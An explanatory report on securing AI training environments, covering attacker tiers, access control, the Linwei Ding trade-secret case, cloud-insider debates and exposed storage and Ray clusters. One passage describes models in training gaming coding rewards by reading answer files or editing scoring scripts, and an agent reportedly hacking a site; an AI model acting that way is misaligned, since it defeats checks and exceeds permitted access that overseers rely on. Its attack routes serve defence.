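# Securing AI training environments: access control, dataset encryption and sandboxing of training jobs

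## What a training environment contains and who attacks it

An AI training environment consists of the accelerators, storage, networks, software and staff accounts that an organisation uses to train a model. Accelerators are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do the arithmetic for training, many operations at a time. A large model occupies thousands of them for weeks or months, linked with storage and a network in a training cluster. The developer uses the cluster to produce the model weights, a very large set of numbers that is enough to run the model.

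Security engineers treat theft and tampering as separate problems. Theft breaks confidentiality, because someone copies data, code or weights without permission. Tampering breaks integrity, because someone changes them so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. A defence against theft often does nothing about tampering. Limits on egress (data leaving a protected environment) hinder a thief but not a saboteur, who only has to change something inside. Encrypting a stored dataset protects it from theft, but the training job still decrypts it and learns from whatever somebody planted in it beforehand. The usual third property is availability, meaning that the cluster keeps working. It matters here mostly because a security check that stops the run leaves expensive machines idle. The baseline controls of RAND, an American research organisation, list algorithms, compute,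 data and the people with privileged access as needing protection.

### One job from start to finish

A training job is one program, usually running on many machines, that the cluster's scheduler starts with specified code, data and permissions. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the site where a job runs into access, storage, computing and management zones, and a single job involves all four.

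Raw text, images and video enter a training environment through a transfer node, a machine between the outside world and the internal storage. They are kept in object storage, which files each item under an identifier instead of in a tree of folders. Other programs then remove duplicates and junk and convert the rest into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A thief would probably prefer the cleaned data because it has already been filtered. A saboteur can add or edit documents, an attack called data poisoning, and may not need to enter the cluster to do it. As RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it.

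Next, a researcher submits code and a configuration that names the dataset and the number of machines. Most of the code that runs comes from libraries such as PyTorch, and anyone who alters a library alters every job that loads it. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that placed a malicious package named torchtriton among PyTorch's dependencies. The code is also worth stealing for the methods in it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these methods can be described in a few sentences, which is too little text for limits on network traffic to block.

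The scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, picks free machines and starts the program on each one. The scheduler, firmware updaters and remote-management chips are all part of the management plane, the systems that control the machines. An intruder who controls the scheduler can start a job with somebody else's permissions or replace the code in a legitimate one. The intruder doesn't need to break any encryption, because the job already has permission to read the data. The machines may also hold data from earlier jobs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left.

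Once the job is running, it uses its credentials to read data from the storage system in large batches, often keeping a temporary copy on local disks that an attacker could also steal. The credentials are a bigger risk than the copies because any code inside the job, including a malicious library, can usually read whatever the job can read.

Then comes the training proper. In the simplest arrangement each of N accelerators holds a copy of the model and works on its own slice of the batch. From that slice it computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the model's error. The accelerators exchange their gradients, average them, and all apply the same update:

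new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here gᵢ is the gradient from accelerator i and η is the step size. Real runs use more elaborate update rules and also split the model across machines. Averaging divides one machine's error by N, which makes an error of ordinary size small. But a contribution N times too large counts for about as much as all the others together, and it reaches every copy of the model in the same step. Gradients also carry information about the data used to compute them, so an eavesdropper on this traffic can learn something about that data. Defective chips sometimes return incorrect results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption, so a defender who sees a strange gradient has to consider a broken chip as well as a saboteur.

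Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. The job therefore saves checkpoints at intervals so that it can restart from the latest one. Each checkpoint is a copy of the weights and of the optimizer state (the running statistics that the update rule keeps). There may be many checkpoints, and one from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model. Someone who can write to that storage can also alter a checkpoint, so that the run resumes from the altered copy after the next crash.

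Finally, the developer releases the weights to its own servers, to a partner or to the public. Each release legitimately moves a huge file out of the cluster, which is good cover for stealing the weights. Once the weights are public, they no longer need to be kept secret. Tampering at this stage means substituting one model for another between testing and deployment. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person confirm versions and permissions before anything goes into production, partly because staff can deploy the wrong model by accident.

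Of all these assets, the weights attract the most concern because, as RAND argues, they are the product of all the spending on data, research and computation, and a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough hardware to run it. Training compute alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

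### Who attacks, and from where

Criminals want money, and will steal data to ransom or sell, or use the accelerators themselves. They do not always target a particular company. In 2024 a group called NullBulge poisoned code repositories on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which could affect anyone who downloaded from them. A rival laboratory that already has compute and engineers may gain more from a training method than from a finished model, because it can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards. It may also be able to get the method without hacking. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about bribes, former employees, and staff who say too much at a conference or a party.

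Insiders already have access that an outsider would have to gain. RAND's interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about how to respond. Some thought model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

When a developer rents machines, the cloud operator's staff also become insiders, because they control the hosts, the firmware and the building. The operator has reason to distrust the developer too, since it runs the developer's code next to other customers' jobs. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users fear for their data, model owners for their weights, and operators for their infrastructure.

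States can use all the methods in the preceding paragraphs and combine them with burglary, interception of communications, tampering with hardware before delivery, and software flaws that nobody else has found. They are also patient, and RAND notes that most of their intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer has a considerably harder problem if its own government is willing to use state power against it at home.

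The last attacker is code inside the job. Some of it is third-party software, but a growing part comes from models, including the model in training. To teach a model programming, developers commonly have it write programs, run them, and reward the ones that pass a test. This training reinforces whatever raises the score, including reading the answer file or editing the scoring script if the program can reach them. The job therefore needs a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. Guo and Tomlinson already class autonomous agents as "insiders". Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face. A coding assistant with broad access to a company's code can also show a confidential method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

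### RAND's scale of attackers

Calling a training environment secure means little without saying whom it is secure against. In 2024, RAND addressed this with a scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, describe the size of a single operation rather than the identity of the attacker.

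| Capacity | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to resist it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
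| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. The specialists helped to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each attacker capacity. RAND then generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks were realistic only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that thinks mainly about criminals may never have considered them.

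The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from a reputable cloud provider and sensible passwords. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and stores their encryption keys in a dedicated system. SL3 is the first level to address insiders. It limits copies of the weights to a few places, puts a restrictive software interface in front of them and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, so that protection doesn't depend on software alone. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

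RAND calls the lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a developer who announces SL3 is stating which attackers it hopes to resist, not reporting the result of an inspection. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of their operations, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" do so. It judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, though a draft standard for it has since appeared. The upper levels are best read as informed guesses, because the specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the rest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

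The scale also covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND deliberately left out poisoned data and sabotage, so a cluster could meet every item at SL4 and still train on an altered dataset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the levels to training methods, but again only to protect them from disclosure. They found 44 routes of attack. Their specialists rated several, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised software packages, as feasible even for OC1. These attacks exploit the defender's mistakes and require little skill.

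### Ordinary standards and the rules in force

Data centres had security standards long before anyone trained large models in them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, tested the most widely used ones, including NIST's control catalogues, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, against a single-owner, single-tenant site dedicated to training frontier models in its gap analysis *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (25 February 2026). It found that the standards work in the environments they were written for and that many of their controls remain the foundation, but that several of their assumptions fail in a training cluster.

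Most traffic in a training cluster is internal, because accelerators exchange gradients with one another at enormous volume. This breaks the assumption behind ordinary data centre security, which relies on firewalls to examine data passing between the inside and the outside. Dividing the network into segments and inspecting the traffic between them is also much less effective in a training cluster, because the fabric that links the accelerators lacks the points where an inspection device would normally sit. These networks also rely on remote direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without going through its operating system, and so bypasses the security software that runs there. Even where monitoring is possible in principle, it may not keep up with the throughput.

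The management plane poses a different kind of problem because it has so much control over the servers. Most servers carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine, replace its firmware and control how it boots, independently of the main operating system. This is very convenient when there are thousands of servers to look after, but it also means that one compromise can spread across the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson add that malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system or even a new disk. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting these systems on an isolated network and giving them the highest level of protection on the site.

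Checkpoints are overlooked because the standards do not define them as critical assets. A conventional auditor may see them as backups, to be kept in quantity and made easy to restore, but they are also portable copies of the model. The think tank wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. It also wants agreed terms for incidents such as checkpoint manipulation, since a response team can hardly rehearse for an event that has no name. Rehearsal matters because the usual response, disconnecting the affected machines and investigating, halts a run in which every lost hour is expensive.

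The single-tenant assumption leaves out rented clusters, where other tenants and operators add their own problems. Otherwise, Guo and Tomlinson, writing five months later, agree with the main finding that AI data centres lack established standards. The think tank proposes an overlay, a set of additions to an existing catalogue, that would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. NIST is also working on overlays, including one for AI developers, but the outline from NIST (2026) starts from the moderate-impact controls, an assumption the agency says it will revisit. It plans to finish the series in 2027, if resources allow.

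The European Union has the most specific rules already in force. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signatories name the attackers they intend to resist, including insiders, put matching protections in place, and report to the EU's AI Office on how far these align with guidance such as RAND's report. These commitments last until the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights, and they exempt any model less capable than one the public can already download. Signing is optional and is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Act is binding, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports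 that the European Commission has been able to enforce it on these providers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about the article that contains the security duty, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is unclear how deeply the office can check the answers, as its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In the United States, data centres are not federally designated as critical infrastructure, and the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one.

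## Deciding which people and jobs may touch data, code and weights

Many attackers use an account or job that already has permission to do what they want. The permissions it holds, and how long it holds them, determine how much the attacker can take or change. Access control grants those permissions and checks every request against them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to load a checkpoint to test it. They first authenticate, or prove who they are, usually with a password and a physical security key. The key signs a fresh random number from the login service. The signature is valid only for the web address where the researcher is logging in, so the real service rejects any signature captured by a fake login page.

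The access system then looks up the researcher's roles, which are named bundles of permissions. It checks the request (the person, action and object) against the policy and refuses anything the policy doesn't expressly allow. If the policy allows the request, the system issues a short-lived credential, a signed token that lists its holder, permissions and expiry time. The researcher's program presents the token to the storage service, which checks the signature and sends the file. Both systems write a log entry. They should log refusals too, because a run of refusals may be the first sign of a stolen account. The log should be stored where the people it records cannot edit it.

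The expiry time is a compromise between reducing load on the access system and cutting off access quickly. A storage service that accepts a token based on its signature doesn't have to consult the access system again, which matters when thousands of machines are reading at once. But if an account obtains a one-hour token and the security team suspends the account ten minutes later, the token may keep working for another fifty minutes.

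### Roles and attributes

Under role-based access control (RBAC), an organisation gives permissions to roles and gives roles to people or jobs. Formally, let U be the set of users (including jobs), R the set of roles and P the set of permissions, where each permission pairs an operation with an object, such as reading checkpoint 400. The organisation maintains two tables. UA ⊆ U × R lists who holds which role, and PA ⊆ R × P lists what each role may do. The permissions of a user u are then

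perms(u) = { p ∈ P : there is a role r with (u, r) ∈ UA and (r, p) ∈ PA }

and the system allows u to do p exactly when p is in that set. Fuller versions let a user activate only some roles in a given session, or forbid one person from holding two particular roles, such as administrator and auditor.

Assigning permissions through roles mainly makes them easier to maintain. If 500 employees need 200 permissions each, granting them individually takes 100,000 entries. With ten roles of 200 permissions each and one role per person, it takes 2,500. When someone changes teams, an administrator edits one entry, and anyone checking who can read a certain checkpoint can look up which roles allow it and who holds them.

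Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow access based on facts about the person, the object, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let someone read a dataset only if it belongs to their project and they are using a company-managed laptop. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, Google had a roughly similar rule that automatically limited network access for employees travelling to countries such as China, North Korea and Iran.

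Using attributes such as a person's project or location keeps down the number of roles. Five jobs across 40 projects would otherwise need 200 roles, but five are enough if a rule also requires the person's project to match the file's. However, a list of who can read a file goes out of date whenever somebody's project or location changes, and anyone who can edit the project field can give themselves access. Developers can combine roles and attributes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists role-based access alongside "context-aware access controls".

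### Five roles and one stolen account

The following scheme is invented, but it shows how the roles in a single training project might divide up.

| Role | Raw data | Cleaned data | Code | Checkpoints | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read, add | Read, write | Read; propose changes to data processing | None | Read those of own data jobs |
| Researcher | None | Read a small sample | Read; propose changes | None without a temporary grant | Read the project's training logs |
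| Training job | None | Read the dataset it names | Read one reviewed version | Read and add in its own run's folder; no overwriting | Append |
| Infrastructure administrator | None | None | Propose changes to cluster configuration | None | Read system logs |
| Auditor | None | None | Read access policies | None | Read all, change none |

The training job can add checkpoints but cannot overwrite old ones, so a saboteur inside the job cannot alter last week's copies. The administrator's row is the least reliable because someone who controls a machine can usually read its memory or disks, whatever the role table allows. "None" in that row is only a policy unless encryption or special hardware enforces it.

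Suppose a thief steals one researcher's account. A small laboratory may well have started with a single research role that can read and write the whole storage system, since this is quick to set up and nobody has to wait for access. If the laboratory has 20 projects with 50 checkpoints each, the thief can copy all 1,000 checkpoints and all the data and code, and can also edit a dataset or replace a checkpoint. Under the narrow role in the table, the thief can access one project's code, a data sample and some logs, but no checkpoints unless a temporary grant is open. The thief can propose a change to the code but cannot put it into use.

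That comparison flatters the narrow role, because researchers also start jobs. If a researcher can choose the code that a job runs, the researcher can use the job's permissions, for example by making it print pieces of the full dataset into a log that the researcher may read. The real reach of an account is therefore

reach(u) = perms(u) ∪ perms(j₁) ∪ perms(j₂) ∪ …

taken over every job j whose code u can choose. The table deals with this by letting the training job run only a reviewed version, so that a second person sees the code before it touches the full dataset. Review slows experiments down. A laboratory could reasonably let unreviewed code run on the sample alone and require review for everything larger.

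Narrow roles do least for training methods, because a researcher cannot improve code without reading it.

### Job identities, expiring grants and second approvers

A training job needs its own credentials. If it uses those of the person who started it, it gets all of that person's permissions, including many it doesn't need, and it may stop when that person leaves the company. If somebody writes a permanent key into its configuration file, the key can leak along with the file.

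A workload identity avoids both problems. When the scheduler starts a job, the cluster signs a token identifying the job. The job sends the token to the storage provider's identity service, which checks the cluster's signature, looks up the job's role and returns a storage credential that lasts perhaps an hour. The job repeats the exchange until the run ends, so nobody has to keep a long-lived secret.

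Someone who copies the storage credential can use it for an hour at most, but malicious code inside the job can keep requesting new ones, as the job does. Anyone who can start a job under a name they choose can also obtain the identity attached to that name, so permission to start jobs needs as much care as permission to read data.

Access grants that expire limit how long a person's account can expose the weights. A researcher who works with weights for four hours a week but has standing access exposes them for all 168 hours of the week. Granting access only for those four hours cuts the exposed time by a factor of 42. This helps less against an intruder who stays in the account unnoticed and waits for the next grant.

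Multi-party approval is meant to stop an intruder from granting access alone. If each account has a 2% chance of being under an attacker's control, and compromises are independent, the chance that the attacker controls both the requester and one designated approver is 0.02², or 1 in 2,500. If any of 30 colleagues may approve, an attacker who already has the requester's account also controls at least one approver with probability 1 − 0.98³⁰, about 45%, compared with 2% for a single designated approver. Compromises are not independent in practice, since one phishing campaign or one flaw in the company's laptops can affect many people at once. A short list of approvers is safer, but requests wait longer. The calculation also leaves out honest colleagues who approve every request.

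### What OpenAI and Anthropic have described

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research clusters as of June that year. The clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's identity service checked logins for signs of risk, and Kubernetes applied role-based access rules to jobs. A key management service stored credentials and released them only to authorised people and jobs.

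On top of this, OpenAI built AccessManager, a service that sent each access request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Storage containing model weights required approval from several people, and access to sensitive resources expired unless somebody renewed it. OpenAI also connected GPT-4, then its main model, to the service. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested a specific role that would grant access to it, and humans checked the choice. This was meant to keep people from requesting a broad role just because it was the one they had heard of.

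OpenAI applied the same idea to infrastructure changes. Engineers wrote the cluster's configuration as code, and several people had to approve a change before deployment. An automated system restored the expected settings, usually several times a day. Without such checks, an intruder could bypass AccessManager by editing the configuration that enforces it. Researchers sometimes needed exceptions to the rules, so OpenAI allowed them and used other controls to compensate.

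Anthropic described its controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires. Anthropic argues that this makes a compromised account less likely to expose the weights and leaves the security team fewer active permissions to monitor. This procedure was one of more than 100 new controls, which also included limits on how fast data can leave its systems. For important code, Anthropic required cryptographically signed changes and sometimes extra reviewers. It used Claude to help review routine edits to less sensitive files.

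Both descriptions come from the companies themselves. OpenAI hired an outside firm to try to break into its research environment, and Anthropic credits outside auditors with improving the design of its controls, but neither document gives the results. The documents also don't report how often approvers rejected requests, which would be the best evidence that requiring a second person's approval is more than a formality.

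The ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who don't have access to systems that process model weights. It deliberately excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its continuing work would include better mitigations against sophisticated insiders.

### An authorised insider: the Linwei Ding case

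Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its AI data centres. According to the indictment, Google restricted sensitive documents on this subject to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's duties did, so the access system correctly let him open those documents.

In May 2022, while a Chinese start-up was recruiting him, he began copying text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google cloud account, and continued until the following spring. He took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in total, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google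 Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, its custom network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, so even strong protection of model weights would not have prevented the theft.

Google had monitoring as well as permissions, but the monitoring missed Ding. According to The Wire China's reporting from the trial, a member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting had removed the details, such as a document's author and folder, that the monitoring software used to recognise confidential material. The software also recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If each of Ding's documents counted as one event, they made up about one in 1.7 million of a year's records.

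A second check failed. Google compared the location of an employee's network connection with the doors where their badge was used, and a mismatch was supposed to raise an alert. While Ding was in China in late 2023, his intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California. This created a detectable mismatch, but Google did not act on it. The intern testified that swiping for colleagues was fairly common after the company began requiring people to come in.

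In early December 2023 Google noticed 66 uploaded files. An investigator interviewed Ding, who denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open several internal documents, and the access system blocked some of them. Google caught him only after someone outside the company reported that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It suspended his access within about an hour, then searched the logs and found the uploads he had made between May 2022 and May 2023.

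So Google had recorded the evidence it needed long before anyone looked at it. Narrower roles would have helped only slightly, because Ding's job required access to much of what he took. Requiring a second person to approve access to every page of technical documentation would be unworkable, since engineers read such pages all day. Limiting and monitoring what employees do with data looks more promising. A system could stop work laptops from uploading to personal accounts, or alert someone when an employee copies far more than colleagues in the same role. Google could also have searched a year of upload records when it first interviewed Ding, and cut his access on the day he resigned.

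How much harm Ding did is less clear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone, and a defence expert found it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, nonetheless harshly criticised Google's handling of the insider threat. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should give Google little comfort, because Ding promoted the company's technology on stage and a more careful thief would not have done so.

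A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would, but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s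 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### Staff of the cloud provider

Google could suspend Ding's account, but a developer that rents machines has no such control over the people who run them. Its access roles restrict only those who log in through its own system, and a technician with physical access to the server doesn't need to use that system.

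This problem led to an argument on LessWrong, an online forum, over what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the ASL-3 standard, commits the company to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, and lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers covered. Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Claude from many of their data centres, so their machines hold copies of the weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, he argued, a corporate espionage team could get nearly unlimited physical access to such a machine, and a competent team could then extract the weights. The dispute concerned machines that serve finished models, but the same reasoning applies to a rented training cluster.

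Habryka thought this unlikely. He guessed there was a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that the policy promised something Anthropic was not doing, but he didn't call the company's choice reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including cloud providers, but would not discuss particular partnerships. This fits the May 2025 report, which requires partners to have equivalent controls such as role-based access and multi-party code review. A second Anthropic employee argued instead that the policy did not cover the scenario, because people at a partner company with access to the weights are insiders, and the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. The employee cited a US government definition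 of insider threats that seemed to support this reading, and doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft. The employee also said that, at the current level of capability, the main worry was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that security that stops most opportunistic attackers was enough to deal with them.

Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and explained that "sophisticated insider" was supposed to mean someone with that access. The employee did not know why the policy instead says "access to systems that process model weights". But the clarification brings back Habryka's original objection,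 because a data centre manager without authorised access to weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not apply. The employee promised to push for clearer wording in the next version.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. A reader who sees corporate espionage teams on a list of covered attackers would not guess that the list might exclude the three companies holding the weights. Another participant raised a problem that is not limited to cloud staff. Criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account and using its access. If a large share of the technical staff count as sophisticated insiders, a promise to stop organised crime that excludes those insiders may not be worth much.

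The evidence is mixed on whether a cloud company's staff have the technical means to get at the weights. One participant defended the providers by citing Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon designed it so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. On this view, being near a server is very different from having access to its data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical tampering. He took the paper as a sign that today's data centres do not meet that standard.

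The NCC Group review is good evidence that a rogue administrator working at a keyboard would be stopped. It is much weaker evidence about a team that can physically open the machine while an executive covers for it, and neither side cited a demonstration on the machines that hold Claude. Because a developer cannot close this gap by changing its own access roles, it needs hardware that hides its contents from the operator and can prove this remotely, which is the purpose of trusted execution environments.

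## Exposed storage, open cluster services and leaked credentials

Approvals and expiring grants apply only to requests that pass through the access system. An attacker can avoid them by finding a storage link that needs no login, a cluster service that runs whatever anyone sends it, or a working key in a public file. These openings usually come from the customer's settings, not from a flaw in the cloud. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* makes Google responsible for the underlying infrastructure and its baseline security, but leaves customers who train their own models to configure protections at every layer.

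### Why machine learning projects are prone to these faults

Training data is bulky, so teams tend to keep one copy in a shared bucket (a named container in object storage) and send each other links to it. Over the years, they add public downloads, licensed data, checkpoints and users' backups to the same bucket. A researcher who wants to give a partner one folder may find it quicker to open the whole bucket than to set up a separate one.

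Jobs often run with broad permissions that nobody deliberately chose. A program on a cloud machine needs an identity, called a service account, to read storage, and if nobody specifies one, the cloud may supply a default. For years, Google's default account for virtual machines came with permission to edit almost everything in its project. Google stopped granting this permission automatically for organisations created since May 2024, but older projects may still have it. Any code that gets into a job running under such an account can reach data the job doesn't need.

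Developers also built many of the tools for trusted networks. A notebook server runs whatever code a researcher types into a web page and shows the results. A job dashboard can start and stop work across a cluster. Neither is very dangerous on a private network with a few colleagues. But a researcher who wants to check a run from home may open the service to the internet, and then any stranger who finds the address may get the same controls. Attackers look for such addresses. Wiz, a cloud security company, put decoy AI services online, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on them with tools adapted to the internals of each service.

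Secrets easily end up in experimental code. A researcher might paste a storage key into a notebook to start a run, then save the notebook to a shared repository. Deleting the key later doesn't remove it from the repository's history. In *AI Cyberattacks*, Wiz reports that 65% of the companies on Forbes's AI 50 list had leaked AI-related secrets on GitHub, including keys to training infrastructure.

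### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

In 2020 Microsoft researchers published code for image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link gave access to the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. The security company Wiz found the exposure in June 2023 and described it that September in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

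Nobody had made the storage public in the usual sense. The link carried a shared access signature, a short text stating what the holder may do and until when, followed by a code computed from that text and the account's secret key:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key, permissions + scope + expiry date + …)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly forge without the key. The storage service repeats the calculation and, if the result matches, grants the access specified in the text without checking who is using the link. Anyone with the account key can make such a link on their own computer. Azure keeps no list of the links in circulation, so an administrator who reviewed the account's permissions would not have seen this one. To cancel it, the owner has to replace the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with that key.

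This link let its holder read, write and delete anything in the account. An attacker could have replaced the published models with versions containing malicious code. The link was originally set to expire in October 2021, but when that date came somebody extended it to October 2051.

The link stayed online for almost three years, until Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz's report. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data. The company's scan of public code had already detected the link, but Microsoft had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. That mistake is easy to make when most alarms are false. Suppose a scanner checks ten million strings, of which 100 are live keys, and raises a false alarm on one harmless string in 10,000. Reviewers then get about 1,000 false alarms along with the 100 real ones. It helps if the scanner can check with the issuing service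 whether a key still works.

The account was already private, so a ban on public storage would not have prevented the exposure. Azure lets an owner refuse all links signed with the account key, which would have blocked the link in this case. Researchers can still share files through links tied to their own login, which last seven days at most. For a permanent public download, the simplest protection is a separate account that contains only the files meant for publication.

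### Ray clusters without a login

Ray is an open-source program that splits Python work across many machines. Developers use it to prepare data and to train and serve models. A user submits a job to Ray's main machine, and Ray runs the code on the cluster with the cluster's permissions. For most of its history, Ray did not require users to log in, so anyone who could reach the job service over the network could run any command.

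The security firm Bishop Fox reported this in 2023, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other flaws reported around the same time but disputed that this was a flaw. In March 2024 another security company, Oligo, published *ShadowRay*, the first public account of a campaign against exposed clusters. The attacks had been going on since at least the previous September, and Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. Many of the attackers were using the processors to mine cryptocurrency, but the clusters also gave them access to database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face.

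Anyscale called the missing login a long-standing design decision. It had documented that Ray should run only on a trusted network and with trusted code. Because Ray is designed to run code, a login would not stop an authorised user from running harmful commands. Oligo objected that the dispute left users exposed. Many scanners omit disputed entries, so a company could fix every flaw its scanner reported and still have an open job service.

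Anyscale's argument holds for a company that has built the trusted network. But a warning in the documentation does not protect users who have not read it, and hundreds of compromised clusters suggest that there were many such users. A login would have stopped strangers who found the service by scanning the internet, which is how these attacks worked, though it would not have made Ray safe to share with untrusted users.

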